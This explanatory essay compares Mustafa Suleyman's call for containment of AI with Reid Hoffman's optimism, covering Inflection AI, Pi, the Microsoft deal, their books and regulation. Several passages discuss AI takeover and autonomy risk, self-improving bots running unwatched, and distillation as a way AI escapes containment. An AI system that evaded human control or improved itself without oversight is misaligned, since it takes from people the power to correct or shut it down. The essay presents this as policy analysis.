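# Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman on AI: containment and optimism compared

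## Inflection AI, the company they founded together

British technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and his American counterpart Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan. They had been friends for more than a decade by then, and they have since argued in public, often with each other, about how to handle AI, which both have spent years building or financing. Suleyman argues that powerful AI needs *containment*, by which he means that people must keep the power to monitor it, limit it and if necessary shut it down, through a combination of technical, legal and social means. Hoffman thinks the way to avoid a bad future is to build a better one and correct the technology while people use it.

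In this debate, *existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. A *pause* is a halt to training more powerful AI, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Developing AI more slowly is a different proposal.

### Two careers

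Suleyman dropped out of a philosophy degree at Oxford to start a telephone counselling charity, then worked in local government and as a mediator in large negotiations. He said on Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a podcast Hoffman hosted in early 2022, that his turn to technology began with the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009. He was trying to get academics and nonprofits to agree on a single position on deforestation, and the talks ended without an agreement. Facebook, meanwhile, had gained about a hundred million monthly users in a few years.

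In 2010 Suleyman founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Masters of Scale, Suleyman recalled that the founders had insisted on an ethics and safety board as part of the sale, and that Hoffman had a seat on it. This was an unusual demand to make of a buyer, and the board doesn't seem to have worked well. By 2022 Suleyman was saying that the founders had made many mistakes in setting it up, and that he wasn't sure anyone could call it a success.

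He later moved to Google itself and worked on LaMDA, an early conversational model. He wanted to release it, but Google did not. In January 2022 he joined Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman was a partner. He has been chief executive of Microsoft AI since March 2024. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had narrowed the job to its most advanced models and "superintelligence". He still had the title in November, according to *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026).

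Hoffman came to AI mostly as an investor. He sat on PayPal's founding board, co-founded LinkedIn, and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion. He has been at Greylock since 2009. He gave money to OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit in 2015, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and served on OpenAI's board from that year until March 2023. He has also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. When he left OpenAI's board, he cited possible conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and with his role at Inflection, according to GeekWire (2026). However, Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, relays a Semafor report that OpenAI had asked him to leave and that he was privately unhappy about it. In June 2026 he told Microsoft that he would not seek re-election to its board.

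### Pi and what made it safe

Inflection started in March 2022 inside Greylock, with Suleyman as chief executive, Simonyan as chief scientist and Hoffman on the board. The company wanted to build a personal AI that would get to know its user over time and eventually act for them, for instance by arranging with an airline's AI to rebook a delayed flight. Its first product, Pi (for "personal intelligence"), came out in May 2023. Pi was a free chatbot available through an app or ordinary messaging services. Inflection trained it to be patient and kind and to ask questions back, while most rivals concentrated on supplying information. Inflection also trained the underlying language models itself, which is expensive. Later that year it raised $1.3 billion, and Suleyman said on Masters of Scale that the 40-person company would use the money to pay for the largest cluster of AI chips in the world.

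About a week after the launch, Suleyman and Hoffman explained the product on a podcast from Greylock, their own investment firm. Asked about safety, Suleyman said that people, or other copies of the model, produced good and bad examples of the behaviour Inflection wanted. Inflection then showed Pi two to four responses to the same question side by side, tens of thousands and sometimes millions of times, until it learned a general policy for how to behave. Inflection also set fixed boundaries. When a conversation turned romantic, for example, Pi would politely but firmly decline. Suleyman argued that people come to trust a system whose limits are clear and whose behaviour is consistent.

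Hoffman added that safety meant "the amplification of the positive" as well as avoiding harm. He had in mind an assistant whose questions help people notice what they like about themselves and bring more of it to their friends and colleagues.

These two accounts are compatible, and neither man objected to the other's, but they lead to quite different tests. Anyone can check whether Pi turns down a romantic conversation by starting one. To check whether it leaves people happier, someone would have to follow users for a long time and compare them with non-users, and neither man offered evidence of that kind. Hoffman's definition also uses "safety" very broadly. If doing people good counts as safety, then a helpful product gets safer as more people use it and holding it back reduces safety, neither of which follows from Suleyman's boundaries.

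Hoffman said that a product designed to hold people's attention could work against what actually helps them, and that it was fine if someone used Pi for five minutes and got something out of it. He took this view from LinkedIn, which he said had aimed to save its users' time. Suleyman similarly said Inflection needed a way to earn revenue that did not reward it for keeping people hooked or angry. On Masters of Scale he said nobody wants a personal AI that sells them to the highest bidder, though he left room for some sponsored content. This promise was easier to make in 2023 than it would have been later, because Pi was free, investors were funding the company, and Inflection had not yet settled on a business model that might conflict with it.

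### The public benefit corporation

The founders tried to build some of this into Inflection's legal structure by making it a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Both men said that directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders and have only limited room to consider anyone else. Suleyman called the choice a "no-brainer" and said it followed from years of conversation with Hoffman about how to make an organisation do the right thing.

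Suleyman and Hoffman emphasized different effects of the company's legal form. Suleyman said it obliges directors to consider people who never pay the company but are affected by its products. Hoffman said it allows directors to stick to a mission, in this case "beneficial healthy AI", when shareholders might prefer something else. The legal form does both, but the obligation means little unless someone can enforce it, and directors decide whether to use the permission. Suleyman called the structure experimental and said it would not solve every problem.

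### The move to Microsoft

The test came within a year. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and almost all of Inflection's staff of about 70 went with them. The most detailed public account of the terms is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. Besides the job offers, the deal had these parts:

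- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders, also for a payment, gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it already gave Inflection and loosened the conditions on it.
- Some of the departing staff would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

The CMA redacted the sums, but journalists had most of them within days. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) put the total at $650 million, and Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gave the reported split as $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. According to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, Inflection was using the fee to pay Greylock and some other investors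 one and a half times what they had put in. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a range of $1.10 to $1.50 per dollar invested, paid partly from cash Inflection still had, and adds that investors kept their shares. All of this rests on unnamed sources, but the figures are consistent with each other and with what Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn at the time, that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome".

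Hoffman was a director of both companies. In its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024, Microsoft told shareholders that he had taken no part in the portions of board meetings that reviewed and approved the deal. It also disclosed that Greylock and a second investment vehicle linked to him had each held less than 10% of Inflection, but gave no exact figures. Three months before the deal, the governance expert Nell Minow had told Fortune (2023) that stepping out of particular votes was unlikely to resolve the conflicts of directors with outside AI interests, because AI now touches every part of a company's strategy. Hoffman's case fits that description fairly well, since for ten months before the vote he had sat on the boards of two companies that both offered consumer chatbots.

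The CMA decided in September 2024 that the arrangement counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. Microsoft had acquired a team with its know-how and the right to use Inflection's technology, which was enough to continue Inflection's consumer plans at Microsoft. The CMA then cleared the deal because it found that competition lost very little. Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and had failed to build or keep its audience. Competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and the CMA thought they could easily copy such features if customers came to value them.

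Hoffman gave his own explanation in a January 2025 interview with Goldman (2025), *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*. He said he still believed Inflection's original thesis, that a trusted companion needs emotional intelligence as much as ordinary intelligence. But the founders no longer believed that a startup in their field could keep training large-scale models, so the people who wanted to continue that work went to Microsoft, and the rest of Inflection would find other uses for the technology. He called this disappointing and attributed it partly to "market realities".

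The CMA heard that Microsoft could give the team resources to continue with consumer AI, which supports what he said about money. Its evidence gives less support to the thesis that people want an emotionally intelligent assistant. The regulator found that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competitors at the time of the deal, yet Pi still wasn't attracting large numbers of users. This suggests that the cost of training wasn't the only problem, though it doesn't prove that nobody wants such an assistant, since a small company also has trouble getting noticed.

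The public benefit form seems to have constrained nothing in all this. The duty applies to directors when they make decisions for the company. It does not apply to employees who resign, and none of the deal terms the CMA describes extends it to Microsoft. Inflection's directors did have to weigh the public benefit before they signed the licence and the waiver, but a duty to balance several interests without ranking them rules out very little. They had a respectable argument for signing, which was that the team could go on building consumer AI with enough money behind it. They could have defended a refusal just as well by pointing to the people who used Pi. Suleyman had described Pi in May 2023 as "a lasting" relationship with an AI, but the remaining company announced a cap on messages in August 2024.

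### The objection that both men profit

Suleyman and Hoffman both make money from AI, and readers have to take that into account. As an investor in AI companies, Hoffman has a reason to play up the benefits and play down the dangers. Suleyman talks about the dangers a great deal, but he also says on Masters of Scale that people who worry about the dark side of AI "need to be actively participating in building" it, which is a convenient conclusion for the head of an AI company.

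Heather Mack, who hosted the May 2023 Greylock podcast, put a mild version of the objection to them: the people who did well from earlier waves of technology seemed to be the ones about to do well from this one. Hoffman granted that he had been lucky. He said that spreading the benefits widely mattered most, and mentioned Suleyman's working-class background and Greylock's work with women and entrepreneurs from communities of color. Suleyman answered with the history of hardware. He said a billionaire and someone on $20,000 a year use much the same phone, and he expected access to intelligence, tutoring and even emotional support to become similarly equal.

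Suleyman's comparison is a decent argument about consumers, but a product can be cheap while ownership of the companies that sell it is very concentrated, as with the smartphone. Neither answer addresses whether a financial stake affects a person's judgement of risk, though Mack had not quite asked that.

Hoffman makes his case for optimism in *Superagency*, his 2025 book with Greg Beato. In the introduction, in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, he lists most of his AI interests and addresses the charge that his optimism is hype and his idealism a way to earn a return. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do enormous good. He adds that his involvement has let him see the progress up close, and that wanting the technology to succeed gives him every reason to watch for dangers and change course.

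Part of this reply is persuasive. The cruder charge, that he says these things to get richer, is weaker than it looks, at least for OpenAI, because a spokesperson told Goldman that he holds his for-profit stake through his nonprofit foundation and that any gains go to philanthropy. An investor also loses money if his product causes a disaster. But the reply mostly defends his sincerity, and a sincere person can still be biased. Someone who invested because he was optimistic, and then spends his days with founders who share his optimism, will tend to see more of the evidence on one side. Hoffman's promise to adapt "if necessary" would be more convincing if he hadn't left out what evidence would make him do so.

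Suleyman's claim about taking part is easier to assess, because Inflection is an example. He was worried about manipulative and addictive AI, and the company he ran made an assistant that refused romance. A critic outside the industry could not have done that. But when he explained the refusal on Masters of Scale, he added that other people might well build romantic companions anyway. His influence over Pi also ended when he left for Microsoft, ten months after the launch. A worried builder can decide what one company makes while he runs it, but containment as Suleyman defines it requires much more.

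## 2023: two books and a disagreement about stressing risk

Suleyman and Hoffman both published books about AI in 2023, while they were building Inflection. Hoffman's, published in March, is mostly about what people can do with the technology, while Suleyman's, published in September, is mostly about how it could go wrong. Both men assume that AI makes its users more powerful, but they draw very different conclusions. While Suleyman was still writing his book, Hoffman told him that concentrating on risk might do more harm than good.

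### Hoffman's *Impromptu*

Hoffman was experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by July 2022, months before the public could use it. He soon decided to write a book about it with its help. In *Impromptu*, Hoffman (2023) asks the model questions, prints its answers and comments on them, in chapters on subjects such as education, justice and journalism. He calls the book a travelogue because he expected it to go out of date quickly.

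Hoffman's main idea is that AI should amplify human abilities. He thinks people get more out of GPT-4 when they treat it as a co-pilot and add their own judgement than when they let it do all the work. He says that this is a choice and that people could use the technology differently. He repeated the idea in interviews that spring, including Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023).

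One of his examples is Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Mintz began requiring his seminar students to write their essays with it and hand in a log of the changes they made to its output. New York City's public schools banned ChatGPT. Hoffman thinks too much of the discussion about AI starts with the risks, as the schools did. When Stanford University opened its institute for human-centered AI, whose advisory board he chaired, he wrote that the question "What could possibly go wrong?" had driven much of the debate, and that he would keep asking what could go right. The reason given in *Impromptu* is that people who lack hope don't notice the opportunities in front of them.

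Hoffman accepts that the co-pilot approach won't prevent misuse, and late in *Impromptu* he grants that his view may seem "overly optimistic or even naive". In a passage about the 1920s, he calls that decade's worries about technology valid, "just as they are today". But he treats misuse as a problem to manage along the way. AI can amplify people's abilities whatever their intentions, so a model that helps a teacher prepare lessons can also help a fraudster write letters.

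### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. They start with a historical pattern they call *proliferation*, in which almost every basic technology, from the plough to the telephone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. Suleyman explained on Masters of Scale that when something is useful, everybody wants it, so more people try to produce it, which drives the price down and spreads it further.

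They argue that the next wave consists mainly of AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones). These technologies have many uses and improve very fast, and some increasingly work without human direction. They are also asymmetric, meaning a small group can do damage far out of proportion to its size.

Suleyman had heard the biological version of this worry at a university seminar shortly before the Covid pandemic. A professor told the audience that a machine for making DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage, and concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience insisted that somebody must have effective controls, and then everyone, including Suleyman, went to dinner. The billion figure is one unnamed speaker's estimate, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Suleyman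 was more interested in the reaction, which he named *pessimism aversion*, the tendency to look away from a conclusion because it is too dark. The term is useful but risky in an argument, because it can be used to dismiss anyone who has looked at the evidence and honestly come out less worried.

The rest of the argument is a dilemma. If these technologies spread unchecked, criminals, terrorists and careless amateurs gain powers that only states used to have, and already weak states may fail to protect their citizens. A government could respond by watching everyone constantly, which might prevent catastrophe but would create a dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that giving up the technology isn't safe either, because societies that stop developing tend to become unstable, and because people need new tools for problems such as climate change and ageing populations. They conclude that humanity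 has to find a "narrow path" between openness and control.

They doubt that it can. The first chapter ends with the statement that containment does not look possible and yet must be possible. The "must" tells readers how much depends on containment, but it is no evidence that anyone can achieve it. For that they offer ten steps, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave*, a 2024 review of the book:

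1. Far more technical safety research, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits to check that safety measures work.
3. Choke points, such as export controls, to slow development and buy time.
4. Critics who build the technology themselves.
5. Companies that pursue a social purpose as well as profit.
6. Governments that build technology, set standards and employ their own experts.
7. International agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties.
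8. A culture among developers that takes safety seriously and shares failures openly.
9. Popular movements that demand containment.
10. Coherence, so that the other nine steps support each other.

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of these naive. They say landing on the moon was a hard engineering problem, whereas an international AI safety programme would be more like ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal as well as the method. They also wonder whether Suleyman himself suffers from pessimism aversion.

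Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that a treaty is easier to enforce when a weapon needs rare materials and large plants, while the book's central argument is that the new technologies will get cheap. Choke points are the best answer to this problem, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. But choke points only delay proliferation, so the other steps have to work before the delay ends.

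### Hoffman's review

Hoffman reviewed the book on LinkedIn, and P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave* reproduces most of his review. He recalls telling Suleyman that the public had already heard plenty about robot takeovers and human obsolescence, and that more of the same might make people panic. But Suleyman felt obliged to describe the risks as he saw them. Hoffman says he is now grateful that he did, and calls the book "the most well-informed and judicious assessment of AI risk" he has read. He likes it because it deals with plausible harms and avoids science fiction.

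Hoffman then makes Suleyman's book sound more like his own. He quotes Suleyman's remark that he is "by default, an optimist", and a passage near the end where Suleyman writes that containment will take an "awesome effort" and looks impossible but must be possible. Hoffman finds hope in this and concludes that for Suleyman, "even containment is an entrepreneurial act".

This is partly right. Suleyman believes that builders should lead. Two of his ten steps are about makers and companies, and he writes that the response has to begin with himself and his peers. As Mitcham and Fuchs also noticed, he sounds like an innovator who expects to find a solution. Hoffman also addresses the subject openly, mentioning a global approach and an obligation to contain the technology.

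But the phrase misdescribes what the book proposes. In the passage where he mentions his peers, Suleyman says that the problem needs "a societal and political response, not merely individual efforts". An entrepreneur relies on others choosing to join, whereas containment includes the power to curtail a technology or close it down against its makers' wishes, which takes laws, inspectors and treaties. At least half of the ten steps depend on governments or on public pressure. Hoffman also quotes Suleyman's line about being an optimist without the qualification that soon follows it, that people who build technology must take responsibility for where it leads.

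Hoffman's original warning against stressing risk deserves more consideration than readers of the book might give it. Suleyman complains in the book about people who accuse worriers of "overlooking the amazing good" of technology, and Hoffman's advice resembles that accusation. But Hoffman was making a claim about consequences, which could be true even if every risk in the book is real. Frightened voters might support bad laws or reject medical uses that would save lives. Hoffman offered no evidence that a sober book would have this effect, and he seems to have decided in the end that this one wouldn't.

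### Misuse and takeover

When the two men recorded their Masters of Scale interview in the summer of 2023, the best-known proposal for dealing with AI risk was an open letter from March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman called the letter "relatively laughable and silly" and said it misunderstood both human nature and how technology develops. Suleyman didn't comment on the letter itself, but he then attacked "doomer-ism" and described talk of AI suddenly taking over as "fear-mongering".

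Both men wanted people to worry about misuse. Hoffman argued that discussing future robot overlords makes a bad outcome more likely, because it distracts from what criminals and hostile states can do with the technology. Suleyman agreed, and named election misinformation and easier cyberattacks as the threats to work on. He said dealing with them would take a lot of work but was "eminently doable".

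Much of this fits the book, where most of the dangers also come from people using AI badly, but the book presents the dangers as larger and less likely to be dealt with. In the interview Suleyman talks about content moderation, new algorithms and making things "incrementally a little bit better", while in the book he writes about engineered pandemics and automated wars and says that nobody has a plan. Peter McCluskey's *Book review* on LessWrong quotes the book's phrase "an existential risk to the species". McCluskey thought the book's overall tone was calmer than that, and that its account of what failure would look like was mostly vague.

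Other readers were also unsure where Suleyman stood. Leong (2023) asked an online forum about this in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?* Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Suleyman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that year, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Suleyman had recently described AI risk both as a big deal and as not a big deal, but had no sources to hand.

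Suleyman cleared up some of this in September, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He distinguished misuse, which was already a problem, from autonomy, meaning AI that acts against human efforts to control it. He put autonomy about ten years away but admitted that people are bad at such estimates. He also said he was giving "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade". When Wiblin pressed him on why he seemed reluctant to discuss misaligned AI, he said he had been talking about tactics. In his view, years of talk about superintelligence had put off the policymakers he wanted to reach, while national security officials understood misuse at once. He thought ten times as many people should be working on misalignment.

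Suleyman was therefore partly choosing his audience on Masters of Scale. This makes the interview weak evidence that he thought takeover impossible, and puts him closer to Hoffman than the two books suggest. Hoffman had warned him that stressing risk could backfire, and Suleyman believed the same about stressing superintelligence. But listeners who heard only "fear-mongering" would not have guessed that he took the existential risk seriously.

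### Slowing down and regulation

The two men had different reasons for opposing a pause. Hoffman thought a pause would do harm even if everyone obeyed it. In *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in May 2023, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that faster progress makes people safer because AI can also defend them. He gave the example of AI warning a parent that a phone call from a child asking for money may be a scam. Suleyman mainly thought that states and companies would never agree to stop. He also argued that stagnant societies collapse, which is a reason to oppose a permanent ban but a weak one to oppose a six-month pause.

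Suleyman wanted to slow some things down. Wiblin quoted a line from *The Coming Wave* about "buying time, slowing down", and the third of the book's ten steps is meant to do that. Hoffman told Cowen that the "slow down" narrative was "actually dangerous", and on Masters of Scale he said governments should ask how to shape AI and spread its benefits quickly. Suleyman did not challenge this. Both men opposed pauses, which obscured their disagreement about choke points.

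Wiblin also asked whether Inflection was speeding up the race that worried Suleyman, its chief executive, since it planned to train models far larger than GPT-4. Suleyman replied that a bigger chatbot was not dangerous in itself, that others would build such models anyway, and that taking part gave Inflection influence. He mentioned the White House, where Inflection and six other companies had signed voluntary commitments in July 2023 on matters such as security testing and vulnerability reporting. Every company in the race can argue that others would build the models anyway, which is a good reason to want rules that bind them all.

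Suleyman wanted some of the commitments to become law. He told 80,000 Hours that companies should have to submit to audits of the size of their latest models, and that the law should stop models from coaching people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also wanted to keep AI out of electioneering, even though voters would lose some useful information. In a post quoted in Leong's thread, he called "strict licensing" of powerful systems inevitable.

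He was less definite about open-weight models, which both men called open source. Another post in the thread says that "naive open source" would almost certainly cause catastrophe in 20 years' time. He told Wiblin that Meta's Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of the day, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and that he was worried about models hundreds or thousands of times larger. He agreed with Wiblin that restrictions had to begin in advance. But in November, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), he said there was no reason to interrupt open source yet and that the time to worry was perhaps a decade away. He admitted to Wiblin that he had "a total conflict of interest" on the subject as the head of a well-funded company selling a closed model.

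Hoffman was blunter about open source, which he told Cowen was "less safe". His main proposal was to base liability on a large set of regulators' safety tests, such as attempts to get bomb-making instructions out of a model. If a model caused a kind of harm the tests covered, its developer would be liable. The user would be liable for other harms. He also wanted developers to be liable wherever they could protect users better than users could protect themselves. He suggested the Commerce Department as the first regulator, with some attention from national security officials.

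A rule like this gives companies a reason to fix known faults. It does less about new dangers, which the tests don't yet cover, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a short list. Hoffman expected the law to require a responsible human owner for every AI, but Cowen objected that an owner could die, go bankrupt or hide behind a shell company abroad while the software kept running. Hoffman conceded that self-sustaining bots were technically possible. He said that if someone released a bot that kept rewriting itself with nobody watching, "We should go capture it or kill it today."

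That is containment in Suleyman's sense, and he picked out the same two capabilities, autonomy and self-improvement, as the ones that might require developers to step back. But Hoffman didn't say who would have the power to find the bot and shut it down.

Neither man thought industry should be left to itself. In December, Hoffman called President Biden's October executive order on AI a "very good start" (Fortune, 2023). Both also disliked the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's essay that autumn in favour of accelerating technology. At the November event that Newcomer covered, Suleyman praised the manifesto's respect for builders but called it hyperbolic and polarising. Hoffman had been similarly critical earlier that day.

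At the same Fortune event in December, Hoffman compared AI with cars. He said that if people had considered only crashes and injuries, society would have no cars and would be worse off. Suleyman replies to a related argument in *The Coming Wave*. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes a passage in which he imagines people pointing to cars, planes and medicines as proof that regulation can handle new technology. He calls this "the classic pessimism-averse answer", because governments are already struggling with other crises. His point about asymmetry further weakens the comparison, since car makers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, and nobody could learn in the same way from an engineered pandemic.

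The two men came closest to stating their difference directly at an event in New York on 12 October 2023. Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi* reported that both men urged governments to regulate powerful AI and opposed pauses. Suleyman said that within ten years the world would need coordinated containment to keep AI under human control. Hoffman was more optimistic and wanted room for further development, so that tools for long-term control could emerge. When someone asked if he would still want regulation under an administration he opposed, he joked that he was "always worried about things that resemble orange fungus". The question was relevant to both men, since whoever wins the next election would take over any power to contain AI.

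Whether to wait for better tools depends a lot on what they are supposed to control. On 80,000 Hours, Suleyman gave Hoffman some support by saying that larger models had turned out to be easier to align, meaning easier to train to behave as intended. But he also said that developers could now get roughly the abilities of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, from models with about 2 billion, which are much cheaper to run. If both observations are right, companies were getting better at controlling their own models while it was getting harder to control who had a capable one. Hoffman's tools would help companies control their models, but they would do much less to stop someone who has a copy of a model and wants to use it to cause harm.

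## 2024–2025: Hoffman's case against relying on containment

In October 2024 Hoffman interviewed Suleyman on stage in San Francisco and began by asking whether it helps to think of AI as a species, a comparison Suleyman had been using. In the podcast of the conversation, Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*, Suleyman proposed calling AI a "new digital species", though he conceded that it wouldn't be quite like anything familiar. He thought a species was the closest match for software that would see what its users see, talk with them and act on their behalf. He also thought the comparison "frames the question of containment in the correct way".

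Hoffman asked what people should try not to do, and Suleyman named two capabilities to watch. The first was self-improvement without human oversight. He said there was little or none of this yet, but he expected teams to start experimenting with it in 2025. The second was autonomy, meaning AI that starts up its own computers in the cloud, uses websites and operates other software with no human in control. Both would make the comparison of AI to a species more accurate, since species change over generations and survive without anyone managing them. AI that does neither is much more like an ordinary tool, so the comparison mostly describes what Suleyman wants to prevent.

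Hoffman didn't dispute any of this. He asked about "the positive side", and Suleyman described patient chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. Later Suleyman told the founders in the audience about distillation, which uses a large model to train a small one. He imagined a two-person team building models small enough to run on a fridge magnet. Distillation is also one of the ways AI escapes containment, because it works on models more capable than a harmless one that reports the weather.

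### The argument of *Superagency*

Hoffman's book *Superagency*, written with the technology writer Greg Beato, came out on 28 January 2025. Hoffman defines agency as people's ability to make choices and shape their surroundings. He thinks most fears about AI, including those about jobs, privacy and misinformation, are fears of losing agency. He uses "superagency" to mean what a whole society gains when many people's abilities grow at once. For example, a car lets its owner travel further, but the owner also benefits when a doctor has a car and can visit the owner's sick child at home.

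In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, a public discussion from the week of publication, Hoffman described the four camps into which he sorts opinion on AI:

- *Doomers* think AI threatens humanity's existence and want to stop it.
- *Gloomers* think nobody can stop it, and expect lost jobs and other bad results.
- *Zoomers* want as much AI as possible, as fast as possible.
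- *Bloomers*, his own camp, want to build it quickly but deal intelligently with the risks.

Suleyman is hard to place in one of these camps because he takes extinction seriously, thinks the spread of technology is almost unstoppable, opposes a pause and builds AI for a living. The camps are based on how hopeful people are and how fast they want to go. They don't cover who should be able to shut a system down, which is what containment is about.

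Much of Hoffman's case is historical. In the introduction he recalls fifteenth-century warnings that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation. Early critics of the car said it was destroying family life, because young men saved up for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts expected automation to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and a few years later congressional subcommittees held hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will. Hoffman points out that American unemployment is lower now than in 1961, and that computers and smartphones have made people more independent.

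These cases are good evidence that people panic about new technology but weaker evidence that things turn out well, because some of the fears came true. Printing did spread heresy, and Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that nearly a century of religious war followed. He says people are bad at such transitions, and that this is the risk that worries him most. Europe recovered from those wars, so the comparison supports his case only if people can also recover from whatever AI does. The critics he is answering doubt this, because AI may come to act by itself and against human wishes. Hoffman reports their objection fairly. He replies mostly that science fiction has shaped people's fears and that forecasts tend to be wrong, though he admits that the point about forecasts applies equally to optimists.

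Hoffman then writes that it's hard for any group to "ban, constrain, or even just contain" a new technology and harder for a country, and he compares global coordination to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. He says that people compete as well as cooperate, that each group is good at presenting its own interest as the common good, and that coordination gets harder as the technology gets more powerful. He doesn't mention Suleyman in this passage, but it directly challenges the central idea of Suleyman's book. When Goldman suggested that humanity could decide how much pain to accept from AI, Hoffman said he had never seen people decide anything that way. He argued that some people have a right to build products and others to adopt them, and he thought only opposition across several industries and governments could stop that.

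Hoffman concludes that the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one that makes much worse outcomes harder to reach. This requires broad access, with billions of people trying AI in ways they choose. It also requires *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's term for releasing AI to many users in steps and correcting the faults found in use. Hoffman and Beato (2025) title one chapter of *Superagency* "Innovation is Safety".

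Hoffman thinks this is safer than prohibition for several reasons. Experts can't foresee every use or fault, so he wants developers to be able to change pace and direction as evidence comes in. He also argues that delay leads to deaths. He told the Council that he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor and costing under $5 an hour to run, and that everyone who could have built it sooner is responsible for the suffering in the meantime. Finally, he argues that developers who stop leave the work to others. In the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, a late 2025 conversation with Aza Raskin, a technologist and critic of the industry, Hoffman called pause letters "frankly dumb" because the developers who respond to an appeal to conscience slow down, and those who ignore it then shape the technology.

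### Seatbelts, audits and state laws

Hoffman's model for regulating AI is the way cars were regulated. Society let people drive, watched what happened and then made rules, including a seatbelt requirement that carmakers resisted. He likes this approach because regulators responded to real injuries and didn't have to imagine everything that might go wrong.

Hoffman told the Council that governments dealing with AI should first protect people against rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid. For most other harms, they should decide what they want to prevent, measure it and make companies submit to audits. His example was terrorist footage on social media. He would charge the platform a fee that rises steeply as more people see the footage, and let its engineers work out how to avoid paying. He would prefer this to a regulator ordering a fifteen-minute delay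 on all posts. He would reserve outright bans for severe, large-scale harm.

Rising fees are a good idea for frequent, countable harms, but they offer little protection against an engineered pandemic, because no fee could match the damage.

That same week Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked Hoffman whether he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease the Biden administration's regulation of technology. Hoffman said "I do", and hoped for more support for innovation. The question was about technology in general, and his complaints in the interview concerned the Biden administration's hostility to cryptocurrency and large technology companies. He still told the Council that Biden's AI order had been "very well developed and handled", because it pressed the leading laboratories to make security plans and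 test their models by attacking them. He expected most of the laboratories to continue these practices without the order. He may be right about most of them, but Suleyman had wanted some voluntary commitments to become law, and a law matters most for companies that would otherwise abandon them.

Hoffman was less friendly to European regulation. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he compared AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China in which Europe wants to be the referee, and said that referees never win and nobody likes them. However, nobody would hold a World Cup without referees.

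By late 2025, American states were passing their own AI laws. Possible's *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025), an episode of Hoffman's podcast, covers new laws in Utah, California and Illinois, including bans on AI therapy and rules on telling users they are talking to a chatbot. It also covers safe harbor laws, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. In his conversation with Raskin, Hoffman likened the Illinois ban on AI therapists to outlawing power looms, or keeping people in horse-drawn buggies to protect a licensed trade. He said with the right liability laws, companies could put a medical assistant on every phone within months and reach perhaps five billion people.

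Hoffman did want some rules. He said he "1000% agree[d]" with Raskin that technology companies should have to give audited answers to a set list of questions, with some answers going to the government in confidence. He also wanted stricter rules for children's products, possibly including reports to parents.

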